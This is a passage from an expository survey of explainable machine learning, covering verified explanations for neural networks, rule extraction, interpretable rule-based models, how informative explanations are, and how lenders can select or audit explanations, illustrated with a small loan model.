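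Koriche and Bounia object that when there are many features, a dataset covers only a negligible fraction of the possible cases, so a global reason fitted to it may miss how the model works. They instead assume that features are independent and discrete and that every value has some chance of occurring. The user sets a maximum number of features, k, and their algorithm finds a set that, with high probability, is nearly the best of that size. The algorithm only needs to query the model, so it works on a black box. It breaks the model's output into components that each depend on a few features and looks for the largest, which lets it detect features that matter only in combination. On neural networks, it found the best set more often than a greedy search did, especially for larger k.

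The algorithm's running time depends on (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take, k is the number of features in the explanation, and ε is the permitted error. For yes/no features and an error of 0.1, this is 216,000 for three features and ten billion for five, so the algorithm is tractable only for very short explanations.

A global reason describes the model as a whole, so it may also fail to explain why this applicant was refused. The best pairs for the whole loan model are {J, G} and {I, D}, which both score 0.72, but neither guarantees this applicant's refusal. The pair {D, G} does guarantee it, but scores only 0.66 globally.

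### What solvers and verifiers can handle

Hardness results describe the worst case, and real models are often much easier to explain. Finding a minimal reason for a random forest is Dᵖ-complete, yet Marques-Silva reports that by 2022 solvers handled forests with thousands of nodes, about the size that companies commonly used. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) show that finding even the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree takes only a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. Each call could be slow in theory, but they point out that tree-based models tend to be moderate in size and that SAT solvers have performed well on such models.

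Proving a rule is much harder for neural networks. The solver here is a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input within a given range changes the network's decision. *VeriX* (2022) used a verifier called Marabou to explain how networks classify images. On traffic signs, the pixels in the reason were mostly on the sign itself. On handwritten digits, many were scattered across the black background. Those pixels have to stay black because white ones could turn the digit into an 8 or a 5. Including them makes logical sense, but few people would recognise them as a reason for the decision.

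Bassan and Elboher's team found that the plain deletion algorithm took an average of 208 seconds on an image of a digit, half an hour on a small photograph and six and a half hours on a traffic sign. They sped it up by merging neurons that behave alike, which gives a smaller network whose output range is guaranteed to contain the original's output. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to show whether a set is sufficient, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This cut the time by 41% for digits, 36% for small photographs and 56% for traffic signs.

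They also checked Anchors' explanations within the same neighbourhoods and found that only 25% were sufficient on digits, 3% on photographs and 17% on traffic signs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but anyone who treated an anchor as a guarantee would be badly misled.

Testing pixels one by one is slow, but testing them all separately and freeing every harmless one at once is unsafe, because pixels that are harmless to free alone may not be harmless to free together. For the loan applicant, freeing either income or debt alone is harmless, but freeing both allows an approval. FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, can safely free several pixels at once by using a calculation much like the one for additive models. It computes an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the network towards another class. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the network's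 margin over every other class, FAME can free the whole group.

The table compares FAME with VeriX+ on the average number of pixels in a reason and the average time. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX.

| Images and type of network | VeriX+ pixels | VeriX+ seconds | FAME pixels | FAME seconds |
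|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave shorter reasons on three, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that its explanations are consistently smaller. FAME's limits are pessimistic, so it may keep pixels it could have freed. VeriX+ avoids this problem, but its minimal reasons depend on the order in which it tests pixels and can still be longer than FAME's. Running VeriX+ on FAME's results removed fewer than nine pixels on average. For the last network it removed none, and the time rose from 7 seconds to 138.

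A digit image has 784 pixels, and these reasons contain between a seventh and a third of them. They also hold only if each of the other pixels changes by at most 0.05, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For traffic signs the limit is 0.01. Nobody could use such a reason as a rule for classifying new images. Still, Wu and colleagues found that a reason's length helps to detect images that the network misclassifies or that are unlike its training data.

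For larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time while checking a pixel. The standard algorithm then keeps that pixel in the reason, so the reason mixes pixels that matter with pixels the verifier couldn't settle. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban separate the two groups in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025). They explained one digit for a network with about 230,000 activations, the simple on/off units between its layers. The standard reason covered much of the image, but the pixels with a confirmed counterexample covered only a small part. Changing those pixels turned the digit into another in a way a person could follow. This network is still tiny compared with a language model with billions of weights.

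Another way to save effort is to rule out only the mistakes that matter. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) let the user name one dangerous alternative, such as mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit. Their method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that mistake. It then uses a binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can change slightly without causing it, which takes about ten verifier calls for 1,000 pixels. The proof covers only the alternative the user named, so the same changes could still turn the stop sign into "no passing".

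## Rules for the whole model, and models built from rules

A lender that explains its decisions one at a time can end up with thousands of rules, some of which conflict. It could instead extract one set of rules that imitates the whole model and look up the reason for each decision there. Or it could replace the black-box model with one built from rules.

### Reading a network's units or asking it questions

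Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on the subject. A classification from 1995 separates "decompositional" methods, which look inside the network, from "pedagogical" methods, which only use its outputs. (Some "eclectic" methods inspect the units but state their rules directly in terms of inputs and outputs.)

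A decompositional method finds a rule for each unit of the network and then combines them. Suppose a small network implements the loan model. One hidden unit adds I and D and switches on if the sum exceeds 1.5, and another does the same with J and G. The output unit approves the loan if at least one hidden unit is on. The rules for the hidden units are therefore "on if I and D" and "on if J and G". Substituting them into the rule for the output unit gives the loan formula.

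This is easy because each unit is either on or off. Units in trained networks often take values in between, so treating them as switches introduces errors. According to Craven and Shavlik, methods of this kind also tend to produce rule sets that are far too complex to understand. Thrun proposed handling in-between values with validity interval analysis, which turns a rule's conditions into ranges of values and works out, layer by layer, which ranges the other units can then have. This can confirm that a rule is consistent with the network, much as today's verifiers do, but Craven and Shavlik note that Thrun had no method for finding a concise set of rules to check. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most extraction methods suit only networks with few layers.

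Pedagogical methods treat the network as an oracle that labels any case they submit, so its internal structure doesn't matter. Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, is an example. It labels the training data with the network's decisions and then grows a decision tree one question at a time. It always extends the node n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of cases and is right about 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives only 10% but is right about half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

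An ordinary tree algorithm has less and less data towards the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can generate new cases that fit the answers so far and get the network's output for them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so some of the generated cases may combine values that never occur together.

TREPAN's questions can have the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?" To build one, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, with or without raising m. In the loan model, with all 16 combinations equally likely, the four features tie for the best single condition. Suppose TREPAN starts with sufficient income. The best next step is to add low debt and require both conditions, because the model approves all four combinations that meet them. For the other 12, the question "steady job and guarantor?"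 separates approvals from refusals perfectly. These two questions reproduce the model, whereas a tree that tests one feature at a time needs six.

TREPAN ends a branch when it estimates with high confidence that at least 95% of the cases there get the same decision. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 questions. The table shows how often the networks and trees predicted the true outcome. C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned its trees directly from the data.

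| Task | Network | TREPAN's tree | C4.5's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 questions and C4.5's had 155. Those questions contained 36 conditions in TREPAN's tree and 155 in C4.5's. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees contained slightly or considerably more conditions than C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy for readability and did not test whether people understood the trees.

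Researchers still use the oracle approach. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) query a network that predicts which recipes a person prefers, and learn logical rules that attach penalties to features of a recipe. Learning time grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so they first compress the features.

### Building a rule set from local explanations

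Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, build global rules out of local explanations. Their algorithm takes a sample of cases, groups them by the black box's decision, and handles each group in four steps:

1. Compute a feature attribution for every case, using SHAP, LIME or a third method called integrated gradients. Keep the features that account for more than 1% of the total weight.
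2. Find sets of features that recur together in at least 1% of the group's cases.
3. For each set, find the smallest box around the cases in which those features were important. A box consists of a range for each feature in the set. If it also contains cases with a different decision, use a small decision tree to divide it.
4. Select the box that covers the most cases in the group, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and so on.

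Each selected box is a rule. To limit the number of candidates, CFIRE ignores any feature set that could gain another feature without losing a case. Suppose debt and guarantor are important in each of ten refusals, and income is important in four of them. These three features form seven non-empty sets. CFIRE keeps only {debt, guarantor}, which recurs in ten cases, and {income, debt, guarantor}, which recurs in four. It ignores {debt} because guarantor was important every time debt was.

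CFIRE's ranges end where the sampled cases end. Anchors can return conditions without an upper limit, such as "more than four months since the last donation", which also cover values far beyond those in the data. But bounded ranges leave some new cases outside every box, so those cases get no rule.

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. They ran it with all three attribution methods and kept whichever rule set was most accurate on the sample. For 687 of the networks, this rule set had at least one rule for every class and was more precise than chance. Anchors met this standard for only 136 networks when limited to about the same number of rules, and for 635 without a limit. Without the limit, Anchors had a higher F1 score than CFIRE on 8 of the 14 datasets, but it needed 2.2 times as many rules on average as it did with the limit. On HELOC,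 a credit dataset, Anchors scored 0.89 with 68 rules and CFIRE scored 0.86 with 14. CFIRE was faster on nearly every dataset. On a spam email dataset, it took about three minutes, while Anchors took over two hours.

Because CFIRE builds each class's rules separately, a case can meet rules for different decisions. In an example about blood donors, the rule for "will not donate" requires a past total between 250 and 4,250. The rule for "will donate" requires a total between 1,250 and 8,500 and a last donation one to four months ago. Someone with a total of 2,000 who last gave blood two months ago meets both rules. CFIRE then applies whichever rule was more accurate on the sample.

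Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* that such ambiguity can be very common. On the HELOC data, an average of 79% of test cases met rules for both decisions when CFIRE used SHAP, compared with 30% when it used LIME. The F1 score was 0.87 with either method, so it does not indicate whether an applicant also fits a rule for the opposite decision.

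As a remedy, they count how often each rule determines the final decision and delete the rules with the lowest counts. Deleting only rules that never determined a decision shrank the rule sets by 5% to 16% on average, depending on the attribution method. When they allowed accuracy on the sample to fall by up to 5%, the rule sets shrank by 31% to 45% and ambiguity fell by 32% to 47%, while the F1 score on new cases hardly changed. But on one artificial dataset, 30% to 50% of cases stayed ambiguous.

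### High agreement, wrong reason

A global rule set can match the model on nearly every decision and still give people the wrong reasons. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender with the loan model. Of these, 560 have a sufficient income and low debt, and another 40 don't but have a steady job and a guarantor. The model approves these 600 and refuses the other 400, who meet neither condition. Now suppose an extraction method returns the rule set "approve if income is sufficient and debt is low, otherwise refuse". It matches the model on 960 of the 1,000 decisions, or 96%.

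The rule set gives reasons for refusing the 40 people with a job and a guarantor, but the model approved them. That mistake is easy to catch by comparing the two decisions, whereas the 400 refusals are more troublesome because the decisions match. Our applicant, who has a steady job and nothing else, would be told that the reasons were insufficient income and high debt. But the model approves people with both weaknesses if they have a steady job and a guarantor. This applicant only needed a guarantor, which is not in the rule set. The same omission affects all 400 refusals, so although the rule set agrees with the model 96% of the time, it gives none of the refused applicants a reason that guarantees refusal.

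Rudin thinks a mistake of this kind led to a public accusation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through features that correlate with it. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

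CFIRE's results show that the choice of attribution method alone can change the reasons in a rule set. For one network that predicts blood donations, the rule sets based on LIME and on integrated gradients both had an F1 score of about 0.90. With LIME, the time since the last donation appears only in the rule for people who will donate, but with integrated gradients it appears only in the rule for people who will not. Rule sets can also differ from the local explanations they were built from. On a breast cancer dataset, the rules CFIRE built from LIME had an F1 score of 0.82, but on average LIME had marked only 31% of the features in the rules that applied to a case as important for that case. With integrated gradients, the figure was 98%.

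One response, proposed in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026), is to require that the rule set match every decision observed so far and come with a documented procedure for revising it after a mismatch. This standard is borrowed from constructive empiricism, a view in the philosophy of science on which a theory only has to fit what people can observe. Müller and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the rules show the model's true reasoning. A lender could use such a rule set to avoid explaining refusals that never happened. But the guarantor could still be missing, because the rule set in the example would pass if nobody in the records had qualified through a job and a guarantor.

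### Rudin's case for models that are rules

If the model itself consists of rules, an explanation can quote the rules that made the decision. This is what Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
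- Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS derived this list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its error rates there are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

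With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. CORELS proved in under a minute that no other list did better by this measure.

Rudin also gives practical reasons for preferring short models. If each entry in a 130-entry questionnaire has an independent 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will have at least one error. Judges also have to combine a score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Anyone can see what the four lines above leave out by reading them.

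Rudin suggests a law prohibiting black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the organisation must prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. It predicts that black boxes would then rarely be used for such decisions.

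### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models must predict less well, calling it a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. She reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more, because it revealed errors in the data that the team could then correct.

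Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show why experience varies. They treat readability as a restriction on which models a learning algorithm may choose. A learned model's error has two parts:

error = lowest error any permitted model can achieve + extra error from learning on limited data

Restricting the choice of models can never reduce the error of the best model available, but it often reduces the error added by limited data because there are fewer ways to fit noise. For example, suppose the best black box has an error of 5% and limited data adds 6 percentage points, while the best readable model has an error of 7% and limited data adds only 2. The readable model then has the lower total error, at 9% compared with 11%. With far more data, the added errors shrink, and the black box may have the lower total, at 6% compared with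 7%.

Recent comparisons also give mixed results on how much accuracy readable models lose. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores on seven datasets, where single decision trees scored between 0.015 and 0.19 below XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. A neural network designed to be readable came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the datasets and was 0.06 behind on the other. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), readable versions of a large model for tables averaged within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable black box on 55 datasets. However, those versions give each past case a weight in the prediction rather than producing a rule an applicant could apply.

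A short list of rules therefore seems able to match a black box's accuracy in some cases but not all, so a lender has to try both on its own data. Rudin acknowledges that finding the best short model is computationally hard and that defining sensible features takes expertise. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods which explicitly search for compact models take significantly longer to train.

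### When the rule that fires is a poor reason

A rule "fires" when a case meets its conditions. Quoting the rule that fired looks like a perfect explanation, but it can mislead even when the rules are the model. Consider this set of rules for the lender:

- If G=0, refuse.
- If I=1 and D=1, approve.
- If J=1 and G=1, approve.
- If no rule fires, refuse. If rules conflict, approve.

These rules make the same decision as the loan model on all 16 combinations. For our applicant, only the rule about the guarantor fires, so the lender says "refused because there is no guarantor". But a conflicting rule would override the refusal if this applicant had sufficient income and low debt, so the rule that fired is only part of a sufficient reason.

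Ordered lists have a related problem, because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed. For a 30-year-old with one prior offence, the rule that applies in the list from CORELS is "otherwise, predict no arrest", which gives no reason. The reason is that a person of that age with one prior offence meets none of the earlier conditions. Finding such a reason is easy for a four-line list but computationally hard in general.

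Rules can also contain redundant conditions, which could be removed without changing any decision. Siala and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A locally redundant condition follows from the rule's other conditions. For example, if only adults have salaries, a rule that requires a salary doesn't also need to require an age above 10. A globally redundant condition is unnecessary because other rules make the same decision in the cases it excludes. The idle job condition in the small tree fitted near our applicant is globally redundant, because another branch refuses everyone without a steady job.

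Siala and colleagues measured how common these faults are by training models with standard software and checking them with a logic solver. In rule sets from Orange, a popular data-mining program, an average of about 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions could fire on the same case. In those from Boomer, the figure was 99%. Boomer's rules are meant to overlap because it adds up the votes of many rules to reach an accurate decision. The overlap is therefore not a fault in its predictions, but it does mean that no single rule accounts for a decision. As with the conflicting anchors, these are percentages of pairs of rules, not of people.

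The branches of a decision tree never overlap, but they often contain redundant conditions. Siala and colleagues checked 196 classification trees from the scikit-learn library. The solver ran out of time on 21, and the other 175 had at least one globally redundant condition each. On average, a third of the conditions in these trees were globally redundant. An applicant who reads a branch of such a tree may therefore try to change something that made no difference. Software that searches for optimal trees did better, but 135 of its 177 classification trees still had globally redundant conditions. On average, these made up 10% of the conditions in those trees.

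Siala and colleagues also prove when a reader can safely take the fired rule as the reason. If no rule with a different prediction can fire on the same case, the rule's conditions guarantee the decision. If the rule set also has no such conflicts anywhere and the fired rule has no redundant conditions, the rule is a sufficient reason, so every condition in it is needed to guarantee the decision. Both results assume that each condition fixes a feature at a single value, such as G=0.

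A lender can check for conflicts and redundant conditions once, before it uses the model, and remove the redundant ones. The order of removal can affect which conditions remain, so two equally correct simplified versions may give the same applicant different reasons. If conflicts remain, the lender needs a solver to find a sufficient reason for each decision, just as it would for a black box.

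## What one rule leaves unknown about the model

Suppose the lender proves that its model refuses everyone with high debt and no guarantor, and gives this rule to the refused applicant. The rule is correct and every condition in it is necessary, but the applicant still knows only part of how the model decides. We can calculate how large that part is.

### Counting the models that remain

A model can approve or refuse each of the 16 possible applications, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible models. Knowing only that the model refused this applicant rules out half of them, leaving 32,768. The rule covers the four applications with D=0 and G=0, including the applicant's own, so it also gives the model's decision on the other three, which leaves 4,096 possible models.

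The rule gives no information about the other 12 applications. For example, half of the 4,096 models would approve this applicant with a guarantor and half would still refuse. An applicant who reads "no guarantor" in the rule will probably assume that finding one would help. In the loan model it would, but that doesn't follow from the rule.

Background knowledge can narrow down the possible models more than the rule does. Suppose the lender also discloses that improving a feature never turns an approval into a refusal, which is true of the loan model. Only 168 of the 65,536 models have this property. Knowing about the refusal reduces these to 148, and knowing the rule reduces them to 84.

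Counting is only an illustration, because it breaks down for numeric features, which allow infinitely many models. Günther and colleagues use a different measure.

### What makes an explanation informative

They compare two sets of models. One contains every model that gives the same output for the case, and the other contains only those for which the explanation is also valid. An explanation that rules out a few odd models has not achieved much, so they call it informative only if the remaining set is less complex. Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of models can fit pure noise. To calculate it, draw n random cases, toss a coin to label each one +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse), and pick the model in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average result over many draws:

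Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) · (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ]

Here F is the set of models, the σs are the coin-toss labels, and f(x) is the model's output, between −1 and 1. The score is 1 for a set that can match any labels and 0 for a set with only one model, because a fixed model matches coin tosses only by chance.

In the loan example with n = 1, the models consistent with the refusal alone can match either label on 15 of the 16 applications, so the complexity is 15/16, or 0.94. Adding the rule lowers the complexity to 12/16, or 0.75, so the rule is informative.

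The rule "if G=0, refuse" has a precision of 0.75 and leaves 5,376 models, not many more than the perfect rule does. But for n = 1 the complexity stays at 0.94, because any other application without a guarantor could be one of the rule's two exceptions. The complexity falls only for larger samples, which can contain three such applications labelled "approve". No remaining model can match all three labels, since the rule has only two exceptions.

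### Rules with and without exceptions

With numeric features, a rule can have infinitely many exceptions. Günther and colleagues prove that if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, a rule with precision below 1 is not informative, however large the sample.

For any sample and any coin-toss labels, the proof constructs a tree that fits those labels. Wherever a label contradicts the rule, the tree makes the opposite decision inside a tiny box around that case. A rule with a precision of 0.95 has 5% exceptions, and the boxes can be small enough to take up less than that in total. Further exceptions elsewhere bring the precision to exactly 0.95. The rule is valid for this tree, so it has not reduced the set's ability to fit noise.

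The construction fails if the tree's depth is limited. A tree with K levels of questions has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and if fitting the sample takes all of them, none remain for adjusting the precision. The construction also fails if the rule has no exceptions, because every case that meets the conditions must then get the same decision. Unlike an anchor with a precision of 0.99, a proved rule is therefore informative even about a tree of unlimited depth.

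The results for other explanations follow a similar pattern:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with exceptions | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Rule without exceptions | – | the model is a tree of any depth |
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP values | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
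| Some case with the other decision | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited |
| Nearest case with the other decision | – | the model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes with each feature, and LIME's weights approximate it. The gradient describes the model only at the case being explained. A slight change to the function around that case can produce any gradient there without changing the output on the sampled cases.

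The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP values use outputs far from the original case. However, they depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the original. With continuous features, a random new case almost never shares a value exactly, so a deep enough tree can give it any output. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* similarly concludes that, for moderately rich classes of models, methods such as SHAP can fail to beat random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Someone with a specific question may do better by querying the model repeatedly.

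If a counterfactual is the nearest case with the other decision, every closer case is guaranteed to get the original decision. Practical software finds a nearby case with the other decision, which may not be the nearest.

### Two repairs

Günther and colleagues suggest two ways to make explanations informative. A developer can disclose that the model is simple or smooth, as the lender did to reduce the candidates from 4,096 to 84, or can instead certify the explanation for a whole region. A certificate for a gradient would give a radius around the case and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. For a rule, a proof that it has no exceptions is enough.

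Both repairs require the recipient to trust the developer or have some way to check. The standard for "simple" is also loose, because any fixed limit on depth qualifies. A tree with 30 levels can have over a billion leaves, and the proof uses samples large enough to need every leaf. An explanation of such a tree is informative by the definition, but a recipient might learn almost nothing from it. Günther and colleagues establish whether an explanation is informative and leave measuring how informative it is to future work.

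### Does the worst case matter for trained models?

Günther and colleagues write that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This seems too strong for rules whose precision has been accurately measured. If a rule has a precision of 0.95 and the next applicant who meets it comes from the same distribution, predicting a refusal will be right 95% of the time, however complex the model is. The theorem is compatible with this because Rademacher complexity is calculated by choosing the best-fitting model after the sample is known. The rule cannot settle the decision for any particular other applicant.

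The theorem also assumes continuous features, but a rule over yes/no features can have more exceptions than any realistic sample could cover. With 60 such features, a rule with two conditions and a precision of 0.95 has about 14 quadrillion exceptions if all combinations are equally likely.

A more serious objection is that learning algorithms don't normally produce trees with tiny boxes around arbitrary cases. Trained models do have exceptions that samples miss, as Narodytska and colleagues found when they checked anchors for small neural networks. But these exceptions don't make trained models as irregular as the worst possible tree.

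*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) compares worst-case and typical explanations. An auditor wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature, such as sex, and can submit cases and receive decisions with explanations. For linear models, the worst possible anchors cover only scaled copies of the original case. The model always treats those copies alike, so the anchors add nothing. Typical anchors are boxes around the case. The auditor can take up to 30 more cases from each box and already knows their decisions. On census data about income, using these cases more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate the model's weights.

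For decision trees, the explanation was the branch that the case followed. In a tree with 1,158 nodes, the auditor needed 10 queries on average to find that the model used sex in its decisions. Testing random pairs of cases that differed only in sex took 160 queries.

These results are encouraging, but they don't contradict the theorem. The auditor knew that the model was linear or a tree, and the anchors had no exceptions. Someone who gets one 95% rule about an unknown neural network has neither advantage.

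### Several valid reasons and someone who chooses

The refusal has two sufficient reasons, one with high debt and one with insufficient income, and the lender can truthfully give the applicant either. Giving both would reduce the number of possible models from 4,096 to 1,024. But a lender that also sells debt consolidation might prefer to mention only the debt.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank refusing a customer who may contest the decision. Having several explanations is useful in a cooperative setting, but in an adversarial one it lets the provider pick whichever is hardest to challenge. They argue that a complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason that could settle which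 explanation to use.

A provider can choose among many explanations of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one person's prediction from a boosted-tree model of income and got different answers about which features mattered most. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A provider can also choose the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values differed even for a case where their predictions matched.

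Disagreement is common in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often disagree. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had run into the problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. Some disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions, but estimation error adds to it. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested LIME on a readable model whose most important features were known. LIME's top ten and the true top ten had only about six features in common. (This was a ranking for the whole model, not for one decision.)

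A provider can get a different explanation by running the same method again. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same refused loan. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. This example is probably not typical, but they found substantial changes in the top features across several datasets and types of model, even when the model was confident. They used 100 background cases to fill in missing features, which is a common setting. They cite earlier work in which using 1,000 made the results more stable but took more computation.

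*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists avoiding liability, promoting the provider's own beliefs and making a profit as motives for exploiting such disagreement. Requiring providers to state how they chose an explanation doesn't necessarily help. In an example from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a provider would rather not report the counterfactual with the fewest changes because it involves the person's gender. The provider picks the counterfactual with the smallest overall distance instead, and afterwards says that distance was its criterion. Both criteria are reasonable, so the claim looks honest. The provider could not do this if it had to commit to a criterion before seeing the explanations.

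### Checking explanations from outside

Refused applicants could pool their letters and check whether the explanations fit the decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses this situation, with an auditor who sees decisions and explanations for random cases but cannot submit cases of their own. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the region where it is supposed to hold, which for a rule means other people who meet its conditions.

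Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs a number of cases roughly inversely proportional to the smallest share of cases that any explanation's region covers, and that a number of this order is enough. The bank needed 59 past applicants who met its rule to test it. If the rule covers 1% of applicants, the auditor needs about 5,900 letters to find 59 others who meet it.

Linear explanations can be far harder to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with d features in which any linear explanation of certain cases is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, which is less than one in a billion when d is 20. They think anchors can be auditable for tables with few features but not for images, where the region consists mostly of unrealistic pictures.

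An auditor who can query the model has an easier task. Yadav and colleagues propose drawing cases that meet a rule and comparing the observed precision with the stated one. By the bound they use, n cases give an estimate that is wrong by Δ or more with a probability of at most

2 · exp(−2Δ²n)

Checking one rule to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 cases. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model uses sex can ignore the explanations and submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex. If 5% of such pairs get different decisions, 59 pairs are enough to find one with 95% probability. Yadav and colleagues recommend auditing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie about them. If the provider answers all the auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses for real decisions, no number of queries will reveal this, so they suggest having a trusted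 third party hold the model.

None of these checks detects a convenient choice among true rules, so a lender that always mentions debt and never income would pass.

### Letting the recipient choose

Another possibility is to let the recipient decide which reason matters. Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, start with a large set of rules that match a neural network's decisions and pick out those that apply to the case. The user ranks a few of them, and the method looks for weights that reproduce this ranking. A rule's score is

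score = (weights of the features it mentions) + w₁ · support + w₂ · confirmation − w₃ · (length / maximum length)

Support is the share of cases that meet the conditions and get the stated decision. Confirmation is how much more often the conditions hold among cases with that decision than among the rest. The method then ranks all the applicable rules, including those the user hasn't seen, by their scores.

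In an example about a benign tumour, a simulated user ranks 10 of the 15 rules listed. The method puts two unseen rules first and third, which are the simulated user's first and second choices. The two full rankings differ only in the order of three neighbouring pairs. This gives a rank correlation of 0.94, although the paper reports 0.41. The method's weights are less accurate. The simulated user's preferences depend most on rules being short and hardly at all on confirmation, but the method gives length no weight and confirmation a large one.

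On three larger datasets, the method placed, on average, between 1.3 and 5.4 unseen rules above the best one the simulated user had ranked. However, Greco and colleagues generated the users' preferences with the same formula that the method fits. Real people may not weigh rules this way, and Greco and colleagues leave tests with them to future work. They recommend ranking 7 to 12 rules, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants to know why a loan was refused. They also describe the rules as matching the network perfectly, which is true only on the data they derived the rules from.

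For the loan applicant, the two reasons have the same length, support and confirmation, so only a preference for one feature over another can separate them. An applicant who could pay off debts but has no prospect of a higher income would reasonably want the rule about debt. But the same procedure also works if the lender supplies the ranking of features, and the lender could give low weights to those it would rather not discuss. Even an honest ranking can hide something the recipient needs to know, because a person who finds rules about age uninteresting may never learn that age affected the decision.

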